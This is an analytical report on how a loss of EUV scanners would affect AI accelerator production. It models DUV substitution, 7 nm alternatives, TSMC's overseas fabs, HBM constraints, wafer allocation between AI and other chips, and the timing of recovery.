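### Three or four DUV exposures for each EUV exposure

For a set of parallel lines, it takes roughly three interleaved DUV patterns to match one EUV pattern, because DUV scanners can print features down to about 38 nm and EUV scanners down to about 13 nm (38 ÷ 13 ≈ 2.9). More complicated shapes can take more DUV patterns.

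Comparing costs gives a similar number. Chris Mack, co-founder of the semiconductor firm Fractilia, recalls the industry's rule of thumb that one EUV exposure costs about as much as three on an immersion DUV scanner, which holds a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. If four are needed, EUV is cheaper, he says in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*.

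A 3 nm wafer with 20 EUV passes would thus need 60 to 80 DUV passes instead, on top of the 50 it already has. Suppose a fab starts 100,000 of these wafers a month and has no spare capacity of either kind. When some EUV scanners stop, fewer wafers get through, which leaves DUV scanners idle, and the fab can use them to replace some of the EUV passes. If k DUV passes replace one EUV pass, the fab can finish

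W = (D + k × E) ÷ (50 + 20 × k)

wafers a month, where D and E are the DUV and EUV passes it can still make. With all its scanners working, D is 5 million and E is 2 million.

| EUV scanners lost | Wafers a month, no substitution | Three DUV passes per EUV pass | Four DUV passes per EUV pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 75,000 | 86,400 | 84,600 |
| 20 of 40 | 50,000 | 72,700 | 69,200 |
| 40 of 40 | 0 | 45,500 | 38,500 |

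In every row, DUV recovers 38% to 45% of the lost wafers. A real fab would recover less, because only its immersion scanners can print such fine layers, and it uses simpler DUV machines for many of the other 50 layers.

Yield would fall too. Mack points out that alignment errors and process variations accumulate when four masks are used. If each extra exposure spoiled 0.5% of the dies (an illustrative figure), replacing 20 EUV exposures with 80 DUV ones would cut the number of good dies per wafer by 26% (0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.74). The 38,500 wafers in the last row would then give as many good dies as 28,500 wafers without this loss. Designers can make errors less harmful by leaving more space around each feature, but this makes the dies bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

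The wafers would also take longer to make. If 70 layers take 16 weeks, each takes about 1.6 days, so a wafer with 130 DUV layers would spend about 30 weeks in the fab. Self-aligned quadruple patterning can print fine lines with fewer exposures. The fab prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves twice as many narrower ones. Doing this twice gives four times as many. The Chinese electronics company Huawei has filed patents on the technique as a way to make advanced chips without EUV, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). The technique saves scanner time but adds deposition and etching steps, and the fab still needs extra exposures to cut the lines to length.

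A fab that wanted to keep its full output without EUV would have to buy more DUV scanners. The extra 6 to 8 million passes a month would take 46 to 62 of them, at an illustrative 200 wafers an hour and 90% availability. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), though that figure probably covers only immersion machines. This remedy would fail if ASML itself had stopped production, because it has 98.7% of the immersion market, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

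A fab also couldn't quickly switch a chip already in production from EUV to DUV. Engineers would have to split each EUV pattern into several DUV patterns and redraw any shapes that don't split cleanly, and the mask shop would have to make three or four new masks for each of these layers. The first wafers would then need months in the fab. Mack doubts that a 3 nm or 2 nm process could be economically viable without EUV.

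The prospects are better for memory, which accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes needed to make a gigawatt of Rubin systems. DRAM is easier to adapt to multiple patterning because its structures are highly repetitive. Micron made competitive DRAM entirely with DUV through its 1-beta generation. Its next generation uses EUV, which Micron says helped it store over 30% more bits on each wafer. If Micron returned to 1-beta, it would therefore produce about a quarter fewer bits per wafer (1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77), a far smaller loss than that of the logic fab in the example.

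How well a company runs its manufacturing process also matters. In June 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated that CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker without EUV, got about a third as many bits per wafer as its Western competitors, and attributed only around a third of that shortfall to CXMT's older process.

### Accelerators on 7 nm

Chipmakers can make 7 nm chips without EUV. In the interview where Dylan Patel gave his scanner estimates, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a shortage of EUV scanners could lead accelerator makers to return to that process.

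Dwarkesh Patel compared Nvidia's 7 nm A100 with its B100, a Blackwell chip. In the 16-bit number format, the A100 does 312 trillion calculations a second and the B100 a little over 1,000 trillion, about three times as many. Some of that gain came from better design, which engineers could repeat on 7 nm. He guessed that a 7 nm wafer would give about half as much computing as a newer one, and that the world has about as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm capacity, roughly 150,000 wafers a month. Each B100 has two logic dies, so the gain per die was only about 1.6 times, which supports his case.

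Dylan Patel replied that the comparison is unfair because Nvidia designed the chips for different number formats. Shorter numbers take less circuitry, so a chip can process more of them. Nvidia optimised the A100 for 16-bit numbers, the next generation, Hopper, for 8-bit, and Rubin mostly for 4-bit and 6-bit. He conceded that a new 7 nm design could use the shorter formats too, but expected it to trail by much more than the difference in calculation speeds.

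His reason is that moving data takes time and energy. A large AI model runs on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread its model across 160 GPUs. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between neighbouring chips at around one terabyte, and between racks at around a tenth of a terabyte. A newer process fits more circuitry on each die, so more of the traffic stays on the fast connections.

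As evidence, he compared Hopper with Blackwell on two Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Kimi K2.5. When both generate text at 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times better, although it calculates only two or three times faster.

However, Nvidia made Hopper and Blackwell on the same process generation, as Dylan Patel noted, so smaller transistors can't explain the factor of 20. That gap shows that calculation speed is a poor guide to real performance, and that better networking and system design can achieve a lot without a newer process. The second point partly supports Dwarkesh Patel's case. Dylan Patel thinks engineers could bring some of those improvements to a 7 nm chip, but not all of them, and particularly not everything in Rubin. He didn't estimate how much performance would still be lost.

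The size of that loss determines how much 7 nm could contribute. Output of 150,000 wafers a month is 1.8 million a year, and a gigawatt of Rubin takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm.

| Computing per 7 nm wafer, compared with 3 nm | Equivalent in Rubin systems per year |
|---|---|
| Half | 16 gigawatts |
| One fifth | 6.5 gigawatts |
| One twentieth | 1.6 gigawatts |

Dwarkesh Patel suggested that 7 nm might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. Even at half the computing per wafer, 50 gigawatts would take three years of the entire 7 nm wafer output he assumed. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because it attributes the whole Hopper–Blackwell gap to the manufacturing process. All three rows assume that the 7 nm wafers used for phones, cars and other products go to AI chips instead.

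Chipmakers could put more dies in one package to keep data on fast connections. Huawei has already done this, going from one die to two in its Ascend 910 accelerators. Dylan Patel objected that designers can do the same with 3 nm dies, so better packaging wouldn't close the gap. His objection matters less in an emergency, when 7 nm accelerators may be the only ones available. But doing the same work with 7 nm accelerators would take more packages, more HBM and more electricity. The newest HBM also depends on EUV.

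TSMC is already using some of the flexibility that would help it after a loss of tools. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors on 15 October 2026 that the company was converting 5 nm machines to support 3 nm production in Taiwan and shifting work between 7, 5 and 3 nm, according to a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

### TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan

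TSMC can move a design to another of its own fabs more easily than to a competitor's because two TSMC fabs can run the same process. The second fab still has to qualify the chip with its own masks and scanners.

| TSMC fab | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | N4, part of the 5 nm generation | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second | 3 nm | 2028 |
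| Arizona, third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | By the end of the decade |

The first Arizona fab could make dies for Blackwell but not for Rubin. In April 2026 TSMC's Kevin Zhang said the fab's results were already comparable with those of the company's fabs in Taiwan, according to Patria.cz, a Czech financial site that relayed a Bloomberg report. TSMC doesn't say how many wafers it makes there, but AMD has shipped millions of server processors from Arizona, and Apple expected over 100 million chips from the state in 2026, according to tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*. We can't convert these totals into wafers without die sizes and yields, but they show that the fab is already busy, so it would have to make less of something else to make more accelerators.

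New fabs take years to reach volume production. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and began volume production there more than four years later. The second fab is moving faster. Monica Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC expected to start moving machines in during the last quarter of 2026, so it would take roughly nine months to go from an empty building to volume production. Machines for the third fab should begin to arrive in September 2027.

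TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. It plans ten fabs and two advanced packaging plants in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. It is also considering a fab in Texas and has discussed using part of Elon Musk's planned chip complex, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). A logic fab without packaging nearby protects only part of the process, because its dies still have to go to TSMC's existing packaging lines.

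These fabs would help most if an accident hit one region and left the others running. They wouldn't help with a worldwide shortage of scanners, because their scanners come from the same ASML queue as everyone else's. By Patel's figures, a fab that starts 20,000 3 nm wafers a month needs about eight scanners.

### Moving a design to Samsung or Intel

Samsung and Intel have processes that compete with TSMC's newest. Both brought 2 nm products to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). The products were a phone processor and a laptop processor, which don't show how well a very large accelerator die would yield. Node names like "2 nm" are also a poor guide to how the processes compare, since Mack says they "almost have no meaning".

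The larger problem is volume. If TSMC makes 90% of the world's advanced wafers, everyone else makes 10%. To replace a tenth of TSMC's output, or 9% of the world total, the others would have to nearly double their own. TechInsights describes an industry-wide shortage of leading-edge capacity, so they are unlikely to have that much spare capacity.

Intel and Samsung also have their own advanced packaging. Intel's EMIB connects dies through small silicon bridges buried in the substrate, and Samsung's I-Cube uses an interposer, much like CoWoS. A buyer could combine one company's dies with another's packaging, but would have to test the combination with HBM first.

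A design made for TSMC doesn't work on another company's process. Designers build a chip from thousands of standard circuit blocks, and each block follows one manufacturer's rules for wire width and spacing. Transistors also behave differently, so a signal that arrives on time in a TSMC chip may arrive late in a Samsung one. Engineers have to rebuild the layout from the new manufacturer's blocks and check its timing and power use. They also need new versions of the circuits that connect the die to memory and other chips, and these circuits are among the hardest to move.

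After the redesign, the chip needs a new set of masks and a trial run. If the first wafers take 16 weeks in the fab and packaging and testing take eight, the company gets its first results after 24 weeks. A production run takes another 26 weeks, so the company would wait almost a year for accelerators even if the redesign took no time and the first version worked. Correcting the design once would add another 24 weeks, for a total of about 17 months. The redesign itself probably takes many months for a chip this large, so the whole move could take longer than getting a new EUV scanner. Moving makes more sense as a precaution, with a version of the chip ready at a second manufacturer before anything goes wrong.

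### More from the scanners that remain

A 5% gain in throughput across the 315 to 365 scanners that should be in service at the end of 2026 would add as much capacity as 16 to 18 new machines, about a quarter of ASML's output for the year. After a loss, though, only upgrades that chipmakers hadn't already installed would add capacity.

Fabs could also lower the dose. ASML's figures for the older NXE:3400C imply that throughput rises 26% when the dose falls from 30 to 20 millijoules per square centimeter. A lower dose would cause more random defects, so fabs would probably lower it first on the layers with the coarsest patterns.

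High-NA scanners are another possible source of capacity, but ASML and TSMC (2026) announced in September that TSMC intends to start using them in 2030. *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* (Huang, 2026) gave the same date in November. The 2030 date is compatible with Zhang's statement in April that TSMC didn't plan to use them in volume before 2029 because they were "very, very expensive". Some coverage, including IO+'s *Pressure on ASML share price due to postponement of TSMC order* (2026), took that statement as a plan to start in 2029. Samsung, not TSMC, plans to start using the machines in 2028, for memory, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電和三星轉向擁抱最先進High NA機台 並攜ASML押注12吋光罩*.

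Intel said in September 2026 that it had processed more than a million wafers with High-NA, according to Jacob. If each wafer went through the scanner once, one ordinary EUV scanner could do the same amount of work in less than two years at Patel's planning rate.

High-NA scanners are also less suited to making large accelerators. They print a field half the usual size, so a large AI die must either be printed in two exposures that join exactly or be split into smaller dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. ASML and TSMC want to solve this with 12-inch photomasks instead of six-inch ones, which ASML expects to raise output by 40%. They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033.

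### What China has made without EUV

China shows what a determined chip industry can do without EUV, because export restrictions have kept ASML from selling any there. SMIC, its leading contract manufacturer, was making 7 nm-class phone processors for Huawei by 2023. Its Kirin 9030 came closer to the density of 5 nm chips, but was still well behind TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. The Pro version, the most advanced chip made in China when it appeared in late 2025, performed like a three-year-old flagship phone, according to an assessment by SemiAnalysis in Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

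Morgan Stanley expects China to raise its self-sufficiency in AI chips from 42% in 2025 to 70% by 2030 without closing the gap in EUV. To do this, China is accepting larger dies and lower yields, with generous state support. Chipmakers elsewhere might make similar compromises if they lost their EUV scanners.

But according to Patel, all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity uses ASML's DUV scanners, so SMIC's chips don't show what is possible without ASML. A better test is the immersion scanner that China has begun to produce itself, as Li (2026) reported in July in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. The first machines were due at SMIC and two other chipmakers in 2026. The scanners can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nm with several.

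China aims to make five of these scanners a year, according to James. If they ran as fast as the illustrative DUV scanner above, five could process about 5,000 wafers a month at 130 passes each, a twentieth of the large fab's output. Even the leading domestic machine uses Zeiss lenses, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026). Patel guessed, with little confidence, that China might make about 100 DUV scanners a year by 2030.

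China's EUV programme is much further from production. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers finished a prototype early in 2025. It generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by December 2025. The team used parts from older ASML machines and from Nikon and Canon, and has struggled to obtain mirrors as good as those from Zeiss. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

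James reported that the prototype had still made no chips by August 2026. In October Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), an article on iXBT. The same autumn, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, compared with about 500 watts in ASML's current scanners. The real gap may be larger, because the company seems to measure the light before the collector mirror gathers it. Langdao expects to take another three to five years to bring the source to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

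ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers first sold chips made with EUV in 2019. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China may be faster because it can study machines that already work. Patel estimates that ASML needed five to seven years to get from a machine that worked in the laboratory to mass production. At that pace, a Chinese scanner that printed its first working chips between 2028 and 2030 would reach mass production between 2033 and 2037.

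## How would accelerator output fall and recover?

Replacing many lost scanners would take over a year, and the available substitutes would cover only part of the gap. Buyers of accelerators would probably notice nothing for the first three months, because the chips due in that period would already have gone through the scanners. After that, the size of the shortage would depend mostly on how chipmakers divided their remaining capacity between AI and other products.

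### From the scanner to the customer

A simple model tracks the wafers that have already passed their last EUV exposure when the scanners stop. As these run out, finished wafer output declines first, then package output, and finally shipments.

The delay between a wafer's last EUV exposure and the sale of its chips depends on how much work remains after that exposure. A chip's upper wiring levels are coarse enough for DUV scanners. Assuming that 18 of a 3 nm wafer's 50 DUV layers come after the last EUV layer, they take about four weeks at 1.6 days per layer. The central estimate in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is that chips are sold about 10 weeks after the wafer is finished, so the total delay is about 14 weeks. If the last layer used EUV, the delay would be about 10 weeks.

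| Weeks after all EUV scanners stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Wafers start to queue at the scanners |
| 4 | The last finished wafers leave the fab |
| 6 | The last dies enter packaging |
| 14 | The last new accelerators ship |
| About 18 | Stocks of finished accelerators run out |

Shipments resume 14 weeks after the scanners restart. Wafers are waiting at all 20 EUV layers, including the last, so those at the last layer can move on at once. A stoppage therefore causes a gap in shipments of about the same length, starting 14 weeks later, provided that the waiting wafers survive. If the fab had to scrap them all, the gap would be 12 weeks longer in this example, because a new wafer takes that long to reach its last EUV layer.

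The estimate of four weeks of finished stock is based on Nvidia's accounts. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s, an older model, in stock at the end of 2025 and probably meant to sell them in China. Epoch AI estimates that each H200 cost $3,480 to make, so they accounted for $2.45 billion of Nvidia's $8.8 billion in finished goods. Counting GPUs as 70% to 80% of the rest leaves $4.4 to $5.1 billion of newer accelerators, valued at cost. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's spending on components in the last quarter of 2025 at $13.4 billion, or about $1 billion a week, so this stock was worth four to five weeks of production.

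Some of that stock was probably in transit or promised to customers, so Nvidia could not have used all of it to fill a gap. Its production has also grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, no comparable figure exists for Google's and Amazon's chips because their manufacturing partners hold the finished stock.

### Who gets the remaining wafers

Suppose a fraction f of the capacity on some process is lost and AI chips had been using a share a of it. Other products had the remaining 1 − a. If chipmakers serve AI first, those other products absorb the loss until they have nothing left to give, and AI output falls by

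max(0, f − (1 − a)) ÷ a.

If chipmakers cut everyone equally, AI output falls by f.

AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers was heading from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. With a loss of 30%, the formula gives zero at the lower share, because the other 40% of the wafers more than covers the loss. At 86%, it gives

(0.30 − 0.14) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 19%.

If the loss lasted three months, AI chip production would lose about 0.56 months of output at the higher share. Under equal cuts, it would lose 0.9 months of output at either share.

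| Capacity lost | AI first, 60% share | AI first, 86% share | Equal cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 30% | 0 | 19% | 30% |
| 50% | 17% | 42% | 50% |

AI's growing share of 3 nm wafers makes accelerators more exposed. In 2026, AI could in principle keep its full output after a loss of up to 40% of 3 nm capacity. In 2027, the largest such loss it could absorb falls to 14%.

Something like this reallocation has already happened once, in memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's HBM sales fell from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the value of the HBM that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used rose from about $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion. But American export controls had just shut Chinese customers out of the market, after a burst of stockpiling. The episode shows that supply can shift quickly between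 customers, though it is weaker evidence of how chipmakers would choose between customers if they couldn't supply them all.

Chipmakers probably wouldn't give AI chips strict priority, because phone and PC makers also have contracts and some are very large customers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together. TSMC would have commercial reasons to keep supplying such customers, even if AI companies offered to pay more. The loss would then lie between the AI-first figure and the equal-cut figure.

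### When capacity isn't interchangeable

The rule assumes that any scanner on a process can print any product made on that process. Masks and overlay limit this even inside one building, where masks are paired with particular scanners. Moving production to another building is harder.

In the worst case, the whole loss falls on lines that make accelerators and no other line can take over. AI output then falls by f ÷ a, or by 100% if f is larger than a. For a 30% loss, that is 35% at an 86% share and 50% at a 60% share. The fall is larger when AI's share is smaller because the same number of missing wafers is a bigger part of AI's total. At a 60% share, a 30% loss could therefore reduce AI output by anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how easily the fab can move work between lines.

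Moving work to another fab also takes time to restore output, because new wafers need 16 weeks in the fab and 10 more before sale. If the original line stopped completely, its last accelerators would ship in week 14 and the new line's first would ship in week 26. This 12-week gap would occur even if the second fab already had the masks and needed no time for qualification.

The effect also depends on which machines are counted in the pool. TSMC is converting some 5 nm machines to support 3 nm production, so the two processes partly share capacity. AI's share of the combined pool is much lower than 86%, so AI chips have more capacity to fall back on. Memory makers' scanners belong to a separate pool because a DRAM fab can't start printing logic dies when a logic fab is disrupted.

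### Why waiting times rise before output falls

A fab with spare capacity can lose scanners and keep its output, but its wafers then take longer to finish.

Wafers don't arrive at a scanner in a steady stream. They come in bunches, and scanners pause for maintenance, so a queue forms now and then even when the scanners have enough capacity on average. The busier the scanners are, the less time they have to clear each queue before the next one forms. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to

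u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of capacity in use. At 85%, this is 5.7. If the fab loses 10% of its capacity and keeps making the same number of wafers, use rises to 0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 94.4%, and the result is 17. The wait has tripled although the fab still makes as many wafers as before.

Suppose a wafer waited an average of six hours before each of its 20 EUV passes (an illustrative figure). It would spend five days in these queues before the loss and 15 days after it, so each wafer would take 10 days longer to finish. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a week would go from 16,000 wafers in progress to about 17,400. Customers would get their chips up to 10 days late. The fab would catch up on the delayed wafers when the scanners came back and the queue shrank.

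The simple model describes a single machine. With many scanners that can do the same job, wafers wait less at any level of use because one scanner is likely to be free, but waits still rise steeply near full use. A fab with 40 scanners at 95% can still handle its workload after losing one, but u rises to 97.4% and the result of the formula doubles, from 19 to 38.

Priority rules decide who does the waiting. If the fab always takes the next AI wafer first, AI wafers barely notice the wafers of other customers. The same simple model gives the following waits after the 10% loss, compared with an average of 1 before it, when the fab treated all wafers alike:

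| Rule after the loss | AI wafers | Other wafers |
|---|---|---|
| No priority | 3 | 3 |
| AI first, 60% share | 0.4 | 7 |
| AI first, 86% share | 0.9 | 16 |

If the fab gave AI wafers priority, they would wait less than they did before it lost any scanners, and phone chips would arrive weeks late. Most of the reduction in waiting would disappear if AI wafers had an 86% share, because they would mostly be waiting for each other.

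When use exceeds 100%, the queue keeps growing. A fab that runs at full capacity, loses 30% of that capacity and keeps starting wafers at the old rate adds 0.3 days of work to the queue every day. After three months it has 27 days of work waiting, and without spare capacity it can't clear this even when all its scanners are working again. The sensible response is to start fewer wafers. Chipmakers short of capacity in 2026 are much closer to this case than to 85% use.

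### Three cases

The table compares three hypothetical scanner losses that differ in size and length. The arithmetic is the same whatever caused the loss. Each case assumes that changes in scanner output reach shipments 14 weeks later, that all wafers in progress survive, and that the fabs were running at full load. The table leaves out finished stock, substitutes such as DUV, and any attempt to catch up afterwards.

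| Case | Who bears the cut | Deepest fall in AI shipments | Shipments fall from | Back to the old rate | Months of AI output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scanners on a process stop for two weeks | Everyone | 100% | Week 14 | Week 16 | 0.5 |
| 30% of capacity lost for three months | AI first, 60% share | None | – | – | 0 |
| | AI first, 86% share | 19% | Week 14 | Week 27 | 0.56 |
| | Equal cuts | 30% | Week 14 | Week 27 | 0.9 |
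| 200 scanners lost, 100 replaced a year | AI first, 60% share | 31% | Week 14 | Month 11 | 1.2 |
| | AI first, 86% share | 52% | Week 14 | Month 22 | 4.8 |
| | Equal cuts | 59% | Week 14 | Month 27 | 7.1 |

**A two-week stop** would be similar to stops that fabs have already had. Finished stock equal to four weeks of sales could cover the lost output completely, and buyers might not notice a shortage.

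The fab could then make up the lost accelerators at the expense of other products. If AI got every wafer after the restart, its output would rise to 1 ÷ a times the normal level, and it would make up L weeks of lost output in

L ÷ (1 ÷ a − 1)

weeks. At an 86% share, that is about 12 weeks for a two-week loss, and nobody else would get any 3 nm wafers in the meantime. At a 60% share the formula gives three weeks, but packaging would get in the way. By Epoch AI's estimate, the four AI designers used 84% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. If the rest was all spare, packaging could run 19% faster than usual, and the catch-up would take between 10 and 11 weeks. Epoch AI warns that some of the remainder probably went to designers it doesn't track, so even this may be optimistic.

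**A 30% loss for three months** reduces AI chip output little or not at all if other products take the cut. But if AI's share of wafers is 86%, other products get none for three months and AI output still falls 19%. For AI to recover the 0.56 months of output it lost, other products would have to go without wafers for another three and a half months. Phone makers would resist that, so the equal-cut row is probably more realistic than it looks. Finished stock could still cover most of the loss, since 0.9 months of output is just under four weeks' worth.

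**A loss of 200 scanners** would leave 140, or 41%, if about 340 EUV scanners are in service at the end of 2026. The model adds 100 a year, roughly the average of ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028, and assumes that the first of these are already being installed when the loss happens. The number in service reaches 240 after a year and 340 after two.

Suppose the loss is spread evenly over all processes and AI chips get priority. If AI chips used 86% of scanner capacity before the loss, their output returns to its old level once 292 of the original 340 scanners are available, which takes 18 months. Shipments recover about three months later. If AI chips used 60%, they need only 204 scanners, and output recovers in under eight months. At the higher share, finished stock would hide only about the first two months of the fall.

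Even when output returns to its old level, it is still below the planned level. Without the loss, those 200 new scanners would have taken the fleet to 540, so after two years the fleet is still 37% smaller than planned. At an 86% share, AI output is still 27% below plan. The gap of 200 scanners closes only if ASML builds more than it planned, and ASML already expects to fall short of demand.

World accelerator output doesn't depend on which company receives each new scanner, as long as that company can make accelerator dies. In practice, that company is mostly TSMC, and the other buyers in ASML's queue would have to let it go first.

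The buildings could also delay the recovery. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in remarks quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected the $52 to $56 billion that TSMC planned to spend in 2026 to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. Until 2028, he said, TSMC would mainly try to get more out of the fabs it has. If the lost scanners' cleanrooms were still usable, the speed of recovery would depend on how quickly the scanners could be replaced. Otherwise it would depend on fab construction, and output would return to its old level perhaps a year later than the table shows.

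The 200-scanner case is the most uncertain of the three because nothing like it has happened. The estimate may overstate the loss, since fabs could print some layers with DUV and ASML might work faster in an emergency. It may also understate the loss, since an event large enough to stop 200 scanners would almost certainly damage other equipment and destroy many wafers in progress.

### Memory plants need EUV too

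An accelerator needs both logic dies and HBM, so whichever is scarcer limits accelerator output. If logic output falls by 10% and HBM output by 30%, accelerator output falls by about 30% and surplus logic dies pile up in front of the packaging lines. The reallocation rule therefore has to be worked out separately for logic fabs and memory fabs.

In theory, memory has the bigger cushion. SemiAnalysis has estimated how much memory a drop in phone and PC shipments would free, and its estimate implies that these devices use about 3.2 times as many bits as HBM. HBM takes about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, so it uses no more than 3 ÷ (3 + 3.2), or 48%, of DRAM wafers, and less once ordinary server memory is counted. A 30% loss of DRAM capacity would therefore not reduce HBM output if memory makers gave HBM priority.

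They couldn't do this quickly, because an ordinary DRAM line has to switch to the right kind of die, the dies have to go through stacking lines that may already be full, and the accelerator maker has to approve the result. Epoch AI lists changes to the approval schedule for HBM3E, one generation of HBM, among the reasons quarterly HBM sales grew so unevenly. In the short run, the pool is effectively the existing HBM lines, and AI took 97% of their output at the end of 2025.

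Suppose, then, that one of the three HBM makers stopped for three months and that it had been making a third of the world's supply (an illustrative share). The rule gives a fall in AI output of

(0.333 − 0.03) ÷ 0.97 ≈ 31%.

HBM enters the package about eight weeks before sale, so shipments could fall sooner after a halt in HBM deliveries than after a scanner stoppage at TSMC. Nvidia had $3.8 billion in raw materials at the start of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the part meant for GPUs was HBM, which puts the HBM at about $1.4 billion, enough for three weeks at Nvidia's average rate of use in 2025. With that stock, shipments would begin to fall about 11 weeks after HBM deliveries stopped. If only the memory maker's EUV scanners stopped, finished memory would keep arriving for some weeks, as logic chips would from TSMC.

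A shortage of HBM is also harder to make up afterwards. Logic dies would have piled up, and packaging might have spare capacity, but the remaining HBM lines are already sold out, so there would be no extra memory to package with the dies.

Designers could make a limited memory supply go further by putting less on each accelerator. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and the newer B300 has 288, yet Epoch AI's sales data count them as equal in computing power, at about 2.5 times an H100 each. Nvidia could therefore make B200s instead of B300s, use a third less memory per accelerator, and deliver the same number of calculations per second. On paper, this would offset the loss of one HBM maker. In practice, the accelerators would be less useful for large models, which run more slowly or need more chips when memory is short.

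### New accelerators and those already running

Accelerators already in data centres don't need ASML, TSMC or SK Hynix to keep running, so a fall in shipments only slows the growth of total computing power. How much it slows depends on how large each quarter's output is compared with everything sold before.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures accelerator sales in H100-equivalents, which are the number of each chip sold multiplied by its speed in 8-bit operations relative to Nvidia's H100. For an individual chip, the top of the estimated range is typically about twice the bottom. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers sold about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2025, 3.0 million in the second and 3.9 million in the third, and that total sales had reached about 20 million by the end of the year.

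About 16 million of those were running. The rest were one quarter's sales, because Epoch AI assumes a chip takes about a quarter to go from sale to operation. If scanners stopped today, shipments would fall after 14 weeks. With the delay between sale and operation added to the model, the computing power in use would fall below plan only after about half a year.

Sales have kept growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. An older fit, which started in 2022, gave 3.3-fold, but it included the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. At 2.5-fold a year, each quarter brings about 26% more than the one before, and the latest quarter makes up about 20% of everything ever sold:

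1 − 1 ÷ 2.5^(1/4) ≈ 0.20.

Starting from 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, this trend gives about 10 million in the last quarter of 2026 and a cumulative total of 49 million by the end of that year. Two later findings in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* fit this reasonably well. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about 25% of the trend's total for that quarter.

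Suppose that no accelerators shipped in the first quarter of 2027, and that shipments then returned to the level they would have reached anyway.

| | Total sold on the trend (million H100-equivalents) | Without the missing quarter's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| March 2027 | 62 | 49 | 20% |
| December 2027 | 123 | 110 | 10% |
| December 2028 | 306 | 293 | 4% |

The total number of accelerators grows 2.2-fold over 2027 instead of 2.5-fold. The lost output is never made up, but later quarters are so much larger that it becomes a steadily smaller share of the total. A year after the missing quarter, the total is about 8% below trend, or just over a month behind.

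That assumes later production isn't affected. If the event also delayed new fabs and products, so that every later quarter came three months late, the total would stay 20% below the trend for as long as the trend lasted. A long loss of scanners would be closer to this second case, since it delays expansion as well as output.

A two-week stop with no catch-up afterward would leave the total about 3% lower than planned. A 19% fall for three months would leave it about 4% lower. After the loss of 200 scanners, with AI first at an 86% share, the total would be about 26% lower a year after shipments began to fall, or nearly four months behind the trend. Even then, it would have grown to almost 1.9 times its size in that year.

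That last figure is probably too high. Part of AI's recent growth came from taking wafers, memory and packaging from other customers, and with AI's share at 86%, little is left to take. The trend may also be slowing already. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July 2026. If quarterly additions only doubled each year, the latest quarter would be 16% of the total instead of 20%, and a missing one would matter less.

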